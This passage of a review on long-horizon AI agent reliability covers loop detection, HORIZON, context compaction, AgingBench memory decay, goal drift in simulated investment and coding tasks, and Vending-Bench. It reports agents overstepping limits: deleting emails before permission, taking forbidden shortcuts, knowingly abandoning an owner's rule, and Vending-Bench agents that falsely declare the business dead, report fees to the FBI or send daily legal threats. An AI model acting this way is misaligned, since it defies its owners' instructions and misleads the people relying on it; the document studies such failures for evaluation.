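A simpler explanation for the high rates is that strong models use a wider range of tools and keep working for longer. A longer run contains more sets of five calls, so it has more chances to cross the threshold. Ambition may still play a part, but testing that would require a separate measure of it, such as the number of subtasks an agent attempts, and a check that the flagged runs were real meltdowns. Khanal and colleagues set the threshold using 1,590 runs on short tasks and left checking it against hand-labelled runs to future work. DeepSeek V3 failed only about a fifth of its very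 long runs, so if all its flagged runs were real meltdowns, they would account for nearly all of its failures.

Evidence from other agents suggests that entropy doesn't distinguish collapse from exploration. In *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior*, Arigbabu (2026) measured the tool entropy of an agent that writes study plans. All six runs succeeded, and each had an entropy of 2.0 bits because the agent used four planning tools once each. Arigbabu treats entropy as a reason to look at a run more closely, since high values can come from useful exploration or from a failure to settle on an approach.

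Tool names alone are also a poor way to detect loops. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026) tested two coding agents on fixing 30 bugs each. A detector that looked for repeated sequences of tool names found three loops in one agent's runs and four in the other's. A detector that also compared details such as arguments and errors found 36 and 19. Yang, Liu and Sun checked eight of the second detector's alerts in one run by hand and agreed with six.

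A more direct test is whether the agent learns anything from a repeated call. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as a call that exactly repeats an earlier one and gets the same result. Rerunning a test after an edit therefore doesn't count as a loop if the result changes. In experiments where the harness summarised earlier steps, the average failure rate across six models was 59.5% for runs with a loop and 33.4% for runs without one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 48% and 12%.

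This doesn't prove that loops cause failure, since a hard task could cause both. Agents can also loop and still succeed. In *Stop Going in Circles* (2026), an agent took the same action in the same situation three or more times in 159 of 334 tasks, and still completed 24 of those 159. A rule that counts only exact repeats would also miss an agent that keeps making small, useless changes to its search. Exact repetition is still a much better sign of trouble than the variety of an agent's tools.

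### Making short tasks longer

The four duration groups contain different tasks, so difficulty changes along with length. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem in HORIZON, a benchmark from April 2026 that builds long tasks from short ones. They measure length by the intrinsic horizon, the fewest actions an ideal agent would need.

The tasks are lengthened in two ways. One adds necessary steps to a single task. For example, an agent that has to make a log file writable must first make it read-only and check that this worked. The other joins several tasks. If two tasks have intrinsic horizons of four and five actions, and the agent needs one more action to check that the second task hasn't disturbed the first, the combined horizon is ten.

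Wang and colleagues applied these methods at several levels in each domain:

| Domain | How they lengthened tasks | Levels | Where success collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | Joined tasks together | 1–4 | At a very low level |
| Operating system commands | Added necessary steps | 1–8 | At a later level |
| Databases | Added necessary steps | 1–8 | At a later level |
| Simulated robot arms | Joined tasks together | 1–5 | Steeply from the start |

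They use "break point" to mean a range of levels over which a particular model's success in a particular domain drops sharply, and they found no universal break point.

Success rates fell most steeply when agents controlled robot arms to move coloured cubes. GPT-5-mini succeeded in 93% of the shortest tasks, then in 41%, 26% and 7% as the tasks grew longer. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 96% to 4%. The compounding risk of failure can't explain this, because an agent with a 93% chance of completing each of five independent tasks would complete all five about 70% of the time. Joining tasks must have made them harder in other ways. In one failed attempt, the agent sent an arm to pick up a second cube while the arm was still holding the first.

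In the robot tests, the model wrote its entire plan before the simulator carried it out. It received no feedback on its actions, so it couldn't use the results to correct mistakes. The test therefore measures how long a plan the model can write correctly in advance, and this result isn't evidence that agents degrade during a run.

In two other domains, websites and operating systems, the choice of starting tasks probably exaggerates the first drop. Wang and colleagues began with tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a baseline run. Some of those successes were probably lucky, so the model would have failed a few of the same tasks on another try, even with no added steps.

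### One cause for each failure

HORIZON also assigns each failed run to one of seven categories:

| Category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Environment | The surroundings change or malfunction, or the agent misses a change |
| Instruction | The instruction is unclear, or the agent overlooks part of it |
| Planning error | The agent chooses the wrong steps or the wrong order |
| False assumption | The agent relies on something it hasn't checked |
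| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent stops following an earlier instruction, even if it is still in the context |
| History error accumulation | The agent builds on its own earlier mistakes |
| Memory limitation | The agent needs information that no longer fits in its context |

Of 3,132 runs, 1,995 failed. A language model judge read the record of each failed run, chose a category for the failure, named the step where it began and gave a short reason. The judge attributed 65% of GPT-5-mini's failures to planning and 18% to memory limitation, compared with 47% and 2% of Claude Sonnet 4's. It more often attributed Claude's failures to the environment (33%) or instructions (17%).

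The mix of failure types depends heavily on how each test works. Planning errors made up 95% of failures in the robot tests, where the model only wrote a plan. In one operating-system run that Wang and colleagues label as an environment failure, the computer stopped returning output, even for a command that prints the word "test". If many of Claude's failures were like that, they are better evidence of problems with the test software than with Claude.

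The judge has to choose one primary cause for each failure, which also affects the results. Wang and colleagues describe the categories as overlapping, since an agent can forget an instruction, make a bad plan as a result and then build on it. In such cases, the judge will tend to pick the first mistake. This may be why it chose history error accumulation for only about one of the 1,995 failures, although experiments such as the running-total test show that earlier errors can cause later ones.

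Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures, including catastrophic forgetting, become dominant as tasks get longer. They break down the failures by domain and by model but not by task length, so the published figures can't show such a shift. Forgetting also looks rare. Together with false assumptions, it accounts for only 2.5% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 4.4% of Claude's. (Another chart in the paper implies a higher share, and the two don't match.)

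To check the judge, Wang and colleagues used 40 failed runs that experts had labelled. They report agreement as kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.61 between two human annotators and 0.84 between the judge and a human. If chance alone would produce 40% agreement, the two annotators agreed on about 31 of the 40 runs, and the judge and the human on about 36. With so few runs, the kappa between the two annotators could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8.

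The judge agreed with a person more than two people agreed with each other, but Wang and colleagues compared it with only one annotator, and their method includes a step to calibrate it. The judge may have reproduced that person's way of reading the categories, including choices the other annotator would dispute. The agreement of 0.84 is therefore good evidence that the judge can cheaply apply one person's labels to thousands of runs, but weaker evidence that those labels identify the real causes.

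### Two models from 2025

All the main results come from GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and in the robot and database domains the judge had only GPT-5-mini's runs to label. (The models are labelled GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one chart, probably by mistake, since the success rates are the same.) Even two models are enough to show that agents can fail the same kind of task for different reasons. On operating-system tasks, memory limitation accounted for 25% of GPT-5-mini's failures, while environment problems accounted for 44% of Claude's.

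The results from these two models aren't enough to support the conclusion that larger models alone are unlikely to solve the problem. Wang and colleagues point out that the gap between the two models narrows at high levels, but any two models will have similar scores once both fail nearly everything, and a much stronger model might still succeed at those levels. Testing the claim would require several models of different sizes from the same family, on tasks long enough to challenge the largest.

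The break points are probably out of date as well. METR's time-horizon estimate for the best models rose from about one hour to about twelve in the year to February 2026. If performance on HORIZON's tasks followed a similar trend, current models would get well past the levels where GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 collapsed. Much newer models still do worse as tasks grow, though, as Claude Opus 5 did in ProgramDistill.

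## Loss of memory and of the assigned goal over many sessions

Each run in HORIZON ended when its task did, but an agent that works for weeks has much more information it could forget. It works in sessions, which are separate stretches of work or conversation, and the model sees what the agent learned in earlier sessions only if the harness saved it and puts it back into the context. An agent can lose facts this way, as well as the rules and the goal that its owner set at the start.

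### What a summary leaves out

When a harness compacts a conversation, the model usually writes the summary itself. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that information left out of the summary does not reach the model in later steps.

Suppose an agent is moving a school's room-booking system to two new servers. In step 10, it installs version 14 of the database program on the first server, notices that some dates come out wrong, and finds that version 13.4 works. In step 35, the harness compacts the conversation, and the summary reads "database installed on server one, dates correct". This is accurate and is enough for the next 24 steps, but it omits the problem with version 14. In step 60, the agent sets up the second server and installs the newest version, 14. No error message appears, and some bookings move to the wrong day.

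The agent could have written the version number in a notes file, which would have survived compaction. But it would have had to realise in step 10 that the number was worth noting, and remember in step 60 to open the file. The harness could also store every step and let the agent search the record, but a search for "database version" might return the failed attempt with version 14, or the version of some other program. The easiest fix is for the agent to check the first server, which is still running version 13.4.

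Coding agents can often recover lost details in that last way, which may be why compaction does so little harm on benchmarks. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, ran agents on long tasks such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a program without its source code. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the harness compacted at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000, although the lower threshold meant many more compactions. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did suffer. Its score on reproducing papers was 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above. (The sample was small, with three papers and two runs of each per setting.)

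Saving the whole conversation to a file before each compaction didn't help, even though it meant nothing was permanently lost. The choice of summariser mattered more. When the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score on the papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6's barely changed.

Rules are harder to recover than facts, because they often exist only in the conversation. In the program-rebuilding task, the prompt told agents not to copy the original program, not to use the internet and to write an original implementation. The harness's instructions were to keep constraints in the summary, but on average the first summary was missing 0.92 of these three rules and the tenth was missing 1.93. Claude Opus 4.6's summaries were missing 0.51 rules on average and GPT-5.3-Codex's 2.73. Part of the rise between the first and tenth summaries may come from the mix of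 models, since the GPT models dropped more rules and also compacted very often. The cheating that Salle and colleagues saw began before the first compaction, so the dropped rules don't explain it.

In 44 real coding sessions, users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary left out 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. A benchmark that scores only the finished program would miss most of that loss.

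### AgingBench: the same questions for fifty sessions

Most memory tests score an agent once, at the end of an interaction history. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, built AgingBench to measure how memory declines over time. Its main test is a series of 50 conversations between a user and an assistant, about 122,000 tokens in all, in one of six settings such as household planning or software development. The user states a set of facts in the first eight sessions, and the agent answers the same questions about them at ten checkpoints from session 8 to session 50. The aging curve plots the agent's accuracy against the session number. Because the questions stay the same, a falling curve can't be caused by harder questions in later sessions.

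A program plans each series as a graph of facts. The graph links each fact to its later versions, to similar facts about other people, and to every question that depends on it. For example, the user mentions a library membership number in session 1, and an uncle's number comes up in session 14. One question is which bank the user's budgeting app works with, and answering it requires the name of the app and the name of its bank, which come up in different sessions. The program can use the graph to calculate the right answer at any checkpoint and to determine whether a wrong answer is out of date or belongs to someone else.

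AgingBench reports four kinds of loss, all of which could happen in the booking example:

| Loss | How AgingBench measures it | On the school's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Share of facts missing from memory at session 50 | The summary leaves out version 13.4 |
| Interference | Fall in accuracy on facts that are still in memory | The agent finds another program's version number |
| Revision | Share of changed facts for which the agent gives a version other than the current one | The school has moved to 13.6, but the agent installs 13.4 |
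| Maintenance | Extra share of stored facts lost after an event such as a change of model | A new model tidies the notes and deletes the line |

The only event in the published experiments is a change of model at session 30, when a different model takes over writing the memory while the model that answers the questions stays the same. A paired run without the change shows how much would have been lost anyway. Zhu and colleagues leave other events, such as flushing the memory or moving it to a new system, to future work. The systems that summarise do so after every session, so compaction is not a separate event.

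They tested ten memory systems with six models, in more than 400 runs. These are the losses for five of the systems with GPT-6 Luna:

| Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the raw conversations | 0% | 37% | 54% | 0% |
| Notebook that the model edits | 9% | 3% | 6% | 18% |
| Summary rewritten after every session | 56% | 21% | 13% | 24% |
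| Latest session in full, older ones summarised | 97% | 17% | 4% | −1% |
| SimpleMem, which extracts facts and searches them | 0% | 11% | 9% | 0% |

Searching the raw conversations loses nothing, but it often returns an old value or one that belongs to someone else. Systems that rewrite a summary keep better track of what has changed, but they lose facts that the user stated once and never repeated.

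As Zhu and colleagues stress, no system does best on all four measures, but some degrade very little with a good enough model. With Claude Haiku 5.5, neither SimpleMem nor the notebook lost more than 6% on any measure.

The two summarising systems also lost so much partly because their summaries had a tight length limit. A summary could be only 2% as long as the history it covered, or about 1,800 words by session 50, and if it ran well over the limit, the software cut text from the end. One user's favourite cosmetics brand was at first 40% of the way through the summary, moved to 93% as the text grew, and was then cut. A longer summary would probably have kept it. The notebook could lose information more abruptly. With GPT-4o mini, a single update deleted 86 notes and left five.

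Changing the model had a large effect on memories that a model rewrites. When GPT-4o mini replaced GPT-6 Luna, the notebook lost 18 percentage points more of its stored facts than it would have otherwise. With the reverse change, it kept 21 points more. Switching to a newer model can also increase the loss. When Claude Haiku 5.5 replaced Haiku 4.5 in the system that keeps only the latest session in full, the memory lost an extra 64 points.

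### Which part of the memory failed

An agent can answer wrongly because it never stored the fact, failed to find it or misread it. AgingBench separates these causes by testing the same question under three conditions. The agent first answers with its normal memory. Then it gets every relevant item from that memory, as if its search were perfect. Finally, it gets the relevant passages from the original conversations. In the last two conditions the agent also sees the competing facts, so it still has to pick the right one.

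Suppose an agent's accuracy is 60% normally, 85% with perfect search and 98% with the original passages. The 25 points gained with perfect search are retrieval errors, where the memory held the answer but the agent didn't find it. The next 13 points are writing errors, and the last 2 are errors in using the evidence.

In one case, six of seven memory systems named the wrong bank for the user's budgeting app. They gave StarlingBank, which belonged to another person's app, instead of ZephyrBank. Perfect search corrected three of them. The other three needed the original passages, because their memories no longer contained ZephyrBank or no longer linked it to the right app. All six had given the same wrong answer, so the answers alone could not show which systems needed better search.

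The test measures recall, which is only part of an agent's work. A direct question such as "Who is my current nutritionist?" specifies what to look up. Accuracy fell when the user instead asked for an email to the nutritionist, and agents often returned a draft that looked finished but had the name missing or wrong. The conversations are also synthetic, and most of the models are small.

The main test's history is short enough for a recent model to read in full. With all 50 sessions in context, GPT-6 Luna still answered 94% of the fact questions correctly at session 50, and Claude Haiku 5.5 answered 97%. An assistant with a history of that size may do best without a memory system. Having the full history is not enough for counting many items, though. In a longer test with 200 sessions, GPT-6 Luna had to count the versions of a fact, such as how many coworking spaces the user had used. With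 the full history in context, its accuracy was 92% when there were six versions and 6% when there were 30. An agent that needs such a count should keep a running tally.

### Goal drift in an invented investment fund

An agent may stop pursuing its goal even if it remembers all its facts. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the context, set a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. At each step, representing three months of trading, the agent read the latest news and bought or sold shares. Each share suited either low emissions or high profits, so the agent couldn't use the same money to pursue both goals.

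Agents faced two conditions meant to make them drift from their goal. The first was pressure, such as emails from unhappy investors and news about more profitable rivals, none of which told the agent to change its goal. The second was goal switching, in which the prompt told the agent to pursue profits first and go back to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. This temporary phase lasted up to 64 steps, and the agent had to notice for itself when it was over.

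Drift through action is the share of available money that the agent invests in line with its goal in an undisturbed run, minus the same share in the test run. If the shares are 80% and 60%, the score is 0.2. Drift through inaction applies only after goal switching and measures what the agent fails to sell. If 35% of the final portfolio is still in high-emission stocks, compared with 5% in the undisturbed run, the score is 0.3.

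All four models drifted under pressure when the prompt simply stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift.

Even with the stronger wording, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted substantially after goal switching, and drifted more when the temporary phase was longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps, with no pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an action score of zero in all 240 of its goal-switching runs, including some with a temporary phase of more than 90,000 tokens, though it sometimes kept a few shares it should have sold. The other models also drifted more through inaction than through action.

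Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They scored the portfolio as it stood at each step, so that an agent could recover:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) / T

Here A is the money in shares that fit the goal, M is the money in shares that don't, and T is the total. A portfolio with 70% in the right shares and 30% in the wrong ones scores 0.3. Cash counts half as much as the wrong shares, so a portfolio with 60% in the right shares and 40% in cash scores 0.2.

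The newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure, but several drifted after taking over from a weaker agent. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 steps. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the original goal. After the longest goal-switching runs by GPT-4o mini, most models recognised the right goal and invested new money correctly, but didn't sell the old shares.

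Menon and colleagues got milder results in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients first. Most models recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o mini. The agent only had to sort a queue, which is a simpler task than investing, so the investment results may not carry over to other kinds of work.

### Run length or competing pressure

Longer temporary phases caused more drift, but they also gave the agent more examples of itself chasing profits. To separate the effect of length from that of the examples, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token, and most of the drift disappeared. They then kept the phase but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, and drift rose as these replies accumulated. They concluded that agents drift mainly because they copy patterns in the context,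 much as models in the running-total test copied their own mistakes.

Arike and colleagues call the evidence from the random strings only suggestive, since most of the correlations were not statistically significant. Another problem is that an agent that copies gibberish can't place trades, so it gets a high drift score without having adopted any other goal. The evidence against length as the cause of drift is stronger, although a repeated token may be unusually easy to ignore.

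In ordinary coding work, contrary material tends to build up as the run gets longer. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave agents 12 coding requests in random order and a rule to follow throughout. One rule told them to save time by skipping a security check. Comments in the code argued against the rule. GPT-5 mini obeyed it at first but was breaking it in every run by the ninth request. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, it hardly ever gave way. (Some owners might prefer an agent that refuses to skip security checks, but the owner in this test had asked for it.)

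The number of hostile comments grew with the number of steps, so this experiment can't fully separate their effects. Violations were generally much rarer without the comments, though in one pair of tests they still rose over time for two of the three models.

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that context length affects how well models follow some rules, even without pressure to break them. It describes a debugging conversation with three rules about things to do and five about things to avoid. As the context grew, models increasingly broke the rules about what to avoid, but they almost always followed a rule to begin each reply with a status line. The difference was significant in three of the four models with detailed data and absent in Gemma 4 31B. One possible reason for the difference is that each status line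 gives the model an example to copy, while avoiding something adds no example to the conversation.

This evidence suggests that competing goals and bad examples cause more goal drift than length does. Prohibitions seem more fragile than goals, since in some models they weaken even when nothing contradicts them.

### Forgotten or abandoned

When an agent breaks a rule, an evaluator should first check whether the rule was still in its context. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. Across 100 sessions, it never deleted an email before compaction, but it did in 30 sessions after compaction and a message such as "continue". It deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the compaction summary had dropped the rule (37%), and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%).

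The next check is to restate the rule and rerun the session from the same point. In the inbox test, this reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Forgetting can't explain the remaining 13, in which the agent may have ignored the rule or taken "continue" as permission.

*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, which tested five models on simulated office and technical work where a forbidden shortcut was available. When the summary left out the rule against the shortcut, agents took the shortcut in 62% of runs across ten kinds of work. When the original rule was restored, none did. In a further comparison, the rate was 87% with summaries that omitted the rules and zero with summaries that kept them. Agents working without the rule had not abandoned it, since they couldn't know that the shortcut was forbidden.

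If the rule is in the context and the agent still breaks it, the evaluator can ask the agent what the rule is. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) reports that models restated their instructions with 97.3% accuracy, yet some of them still broke those instructions. It calls the share of runs where this happens the "knows-but-violates" rate. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) also distinguishes recalling a rule from following it. The question itself reminds the agent of the rule, so the evaluator should ask it in a copy of the run, and a correct answer doesn't prove that the agent was considering the rule when it acted.

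The text an agent writes while working is better evidence of whether it broke a rule knowingly. Saebo and colleagues used another model as a judge to look for violations that the agent had explicitly planned. For GPT-5 mini and the security check, the judge found none at the start but found them in every run by the ninth request, so the agent was knowingly abandoning the rule. Violations also rose in the tests without hostile comments, but the judge didn't find such plans behind them, so they were probably slips.

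An agent can report a competing goal as its own without having lost the original instruction or openly rejected it. When Arike and colleagues asked agents to state their goal at the end of the hardest test, GPT-4o mini gave the competing goal in most runs, although the original was still in its context.

Wang and colleagues also tried keeping rules out of the summary. A small model read each user message and copied any lasting rule to a separate list, which the harness added after the summary. The list kept more than 90% of the rules, while ordinary summarisers kept 17% on average. That 17% is far below the 81% of instructions that survived in the real coding sessions, probably because Wang and colleagues mostly tested open models and placed a single rule at the start of 100,000 tokens of other material. With the list, agents chose the permitted action in 93–96% of two-option questions, up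 from about 54%, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. If an agent breaks a rule on such a list, the evaluator knows that a bad summary was not the cause.

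## Vending-Bench: a simulated business run for a year

An agent that runs a shop has to remember what it has ordered, notice what sells and keep working towards a profit for months. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses, built a test around a very small shop, a vending machine. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the first version, in which each task was easy, such as ordering crisps or changing a price. The test was meant to measure whether agents could keep doing easy things properly over a long run. The models tested in the paper are now old. In the current version, Vending-Bench 2, agents run the machine for a simulated year.

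### A day at the machine

In the first version, the agent started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. Each morning it received a list of what had sold and any new email. It searched the web for wholesalers and emailed them its orders, and GPT-4o wrote their replies using real information about each company. The goods reached a storage room a few days later. The agent gave instructions to a second agent, which stood in for a human helper, to stock the machine, collect the cash or change prices. Each action advanced the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours, and the agent could also skip to the next morning.

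The software calculated each product's sales with a formula that used a reference price, a base level of sales and a price elasticity, which is how strongly sales fall when the price rises. It then adjusted the result for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety of products, and added random noise.

The agent saw only the last 30,000 tokens of its history. To keep information for longer, it could write to a scratchpad, a list of labelled values or a searchable database. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the fee for 10 days in a row. Most runs used about 25 million tokens. The model wrote about half of the messages, and rereading up to 30,000 tokens of recent history for each of those 1,000 messages would account for nearly all of that total.

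The score was the agent's net worth at the end, counting unsold stock at cost. Each model had five runs. For comparison, one person who knew nothing about the test played it for five hours through a chat window.

| | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Average days until sales stopped | Share of run until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 80% |
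| Human | $844 | $844 | 67 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 | 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average was more than two and a half times the human's result, but it made money in only three of its five runs and sold nothing in one. The human said afterwards that they would have been very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they played, which is plausible but can't be confirmed from a single attempt.

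### A delivery later in the day

Most failures began the same way. A supplier's email gave an order's delivery date. That morning, the agent assumed the goods were already in storage and told its helper to stock the machine. If the delivery wasn't coming until later in the day, the helper reported an error. A person would have checked again in the afternoon, but the agents tried to solve a problem that didn't exist.

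In the shortest Claude 3.5 Sonnet run, the agent searched for a support team that the simulation didn't have, then announced that it was closing the business. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it reported the charges to the FBI as a financial crime. The harness kept prompting the agent to continue, and the agent kept replying that the business was dead, although it still had $476.

Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before the goods came, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It sent the supplier a legal threat every day, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. Khanal and colleagues' entropy measure might well have missed this, since an agent that mostly sends emails uses few different tools. An o3-mini agent began to write the names of its tools in ordinary text instead of calling them, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the run ended.

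Recovery was rare but possible. A Gemini 2.0 Flash agent declared early that its business had failed and wrote hundreds of messages complaining about its existence. Then it noticed the date on an old delivery email, restocked the machine and made some sales.

Few agents recovered once announcements of failure filled much of their context. This may be due to self-conditioning, which Sinha and colleagues found in the running-total test. An evaluator could test this by replacing the announcements with neutral notes and checking whether the agent goes back to work.

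Many of these meltdowns might not have happened if the email had given a delivery time. Their frequency therefore partly reflects an accident of the simulation's design, and is a poor guide to how often agents would break down in another business. The design is less of an excuse for how badly the agents reacted, since waiting a few hours would have solved the problem.

### Full memory and the end of sales

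Backlund and Petersson's "days until sales stop" is the number of simulated days before an agent's sales stop for good, averaged over its runs. They also give it as a share of the whole run. The person was still selling when the five hours ended, so their share is 100%, and 67 days is only how far they got in that time. Every model's average share was below 100%.

This measure detects a complete stop but not a slow decline. An agent whose sales fell from 20 items a day to one would still score 100%. The number of days also depends on how quickly the agent uses its 2,000 messages. The longest o3-mini run lasted 222 days, at about nine messages a day. An agent that checked its stock more often would have had fewer days to sell anything.

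To find out whether long inputs caused the breakdowns, Backlund and Petersson compared the day on which sales stopped with the day on which the 30,000 tokens of memory filled up:

| Model | Sales stopped (day) | Memory full (day) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 | +51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 | +34 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 | +15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 | +14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 | +6 |
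| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 | +3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 | +2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 | −24 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 | −86 |

The correlation between the two columns is only 0.167, and Vending-Bench concludes that a growing input can't be the whole explanation. But leaving out one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, raises the correlation to 0.81. The higher figure doesn't show that full memory causes breakdowns either, because an agent that uses few messages a day will tend to reach both points later. Both correlations are weak evidence, because they rest on at most nine averages, each from five very different runs.

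The timing is better evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory filled, and its input had stopped growing by then, so growth can't have ended its sales. Forgetting still could have. Once the memory is full, every new message pushes out old text, and if the agent lost something important this way, one would expect a breakdown some weeks later. The paper's abstract suggests that the breakdowns don't stem from memory limits, but the timing can't show that.

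Two other findings are evidence against forgetting as the main cause. GPT-4o mini did worse with 60,000 tokens of memory than with 10,000, though again each setting had only five runs. And the delivery emails that confused the agents were only a few days old, so they were probably still in the context.

### A harder year and a simpler score

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version, some suppliers now try to exploit the agent by quoting unreasonable prices, or by offering one deal and then switching to a worse one. Honest suppliers also bargain for as much as they can get. Deliveries may come late, trusted suppliers may go out of business, and unhappy customers may demand refunds at any time, but the agent has better tools than before for taking notes and setting reminders.

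Every agent now runs for 365 simulated days unless it fails to pay the daily fee for more than 10 days in a row, so a careful agent no longer loses selling days by sending more messages. The agent still starts with $500, but its score is now its final bank balance, as explained in its instructions.

The new scoring would have made a large difference to the results of the first version. Of the ten runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, only one ended with more than $500 in cash. In the run with the highest net worth, Sonnet kept ordering new goods when the machine ran low instead of using what it had in storage, and that stock would be worth nothing under the new rules.

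A full simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, about 8 to 16 per day, and 60 to 100 million tokens. Andon Labs describes these as output tokens, but that would mean at least 10,000 per message, so the total probably includes history that the harness re-sends.

In the first version, every model used its tools less over time, though the averages fell partly because runs ended. Andon Labs now observes that the top models use tools at a consistent rate through the year and show no signs of degradation. Those models also find good prices by negotiating persistently or changing suppliers.

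A steady rate of tool use is weak evidence of consistently good work. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, sent its legal threats every day, and an agent could make as many calls in December as in January while choosing worse suppliers. Tool use can also fall for harmless reasons, such as when an agent learns to place fewer, larger orders.

### Which gaps between models are real

Andon Labs added several models in September 2026 and reported them in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Together with the leaderboard from the same week, the main results were:

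| Model | Average final balance | Runs | Published spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 5 | ± $1,074 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 6 | none |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 5 | ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 5 | ± $1,181 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 6 | none |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 6 | none |

The leaderboard doesn't define its ± figures. If they are standard deviations, they describe how much single runs differ, and the averages of five runs are more precise than the figures suggest. GPT-6 Astra's lead of $4,333 over Claude Opus 5 would then be about four times its standard error and almost certainly real. If they are standard errors of the averages, the lead is only 1.8 times its standard error and could plausibly be luck. On either reading, the results don't show whether Opus 5 is better than Opus 4.7. The $1,947 drop from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 could also be chance.

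By mid-November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. People could probably do much better. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000 in the year, nearly four times Gemini's balance. That figure is calculated from the simulation, and nobody has earned that much in a recorded run.

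### Good bargains and steady work

A high final balance doesn't prove that an agent kept working, because an idle agent misses out on further profits but loses only the $2 daily fee. An agent that had $8,000 on day 200 and then did nothing would pay the fee for another 165 days and finish with $7,670. That would have placed ninth on September's leaderboard, just ahead of GPT-5.5.

In the first version, GPT-4o mini sold more items than the person, 473 on average compared with 344, but made far less money. Its prices were too low, and its net worth grew by only 17 cents for each item sold, while the person's grew by $1.00.

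A daily record of sales and margins would separate bargaining from endurance. Here are two invented agents that finish the year with the same balance:

| | Profit per item | Items sold per day, by quarter | Final balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard bargainer | $1.60 | 30, 18, 9, 3 | $8,530 |
| Steady trader | $0.80 | 30, 30, 30, 30 | $8,530 |

The agent that bargains hard makes twice as much on each sale, but its business has almost stopped by autumn. The steadier agent overpays but keeps up its pace all year. An owner who wanted an agent for a second year would do better with the steadier one, perhaps negotiating prices on its behalf.

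Andon Labs publishes a curve of each model's balance over the year, averaged over its runs. One such chart, in Petersson's conference talk *Vending-Bench* (2026), shows GPT-5.5 overtaking Claude Fable 5 late in the year. GPT-5.5 must have been earning more per day by then, but the curve doesn't show whether it was selling more or buying more cheaply. Averaging can also make one agent's total collapse look like a mild slowdown. If five agents each sell 30 items a day and one stops working on day 180, the average falls from 30 to 24.

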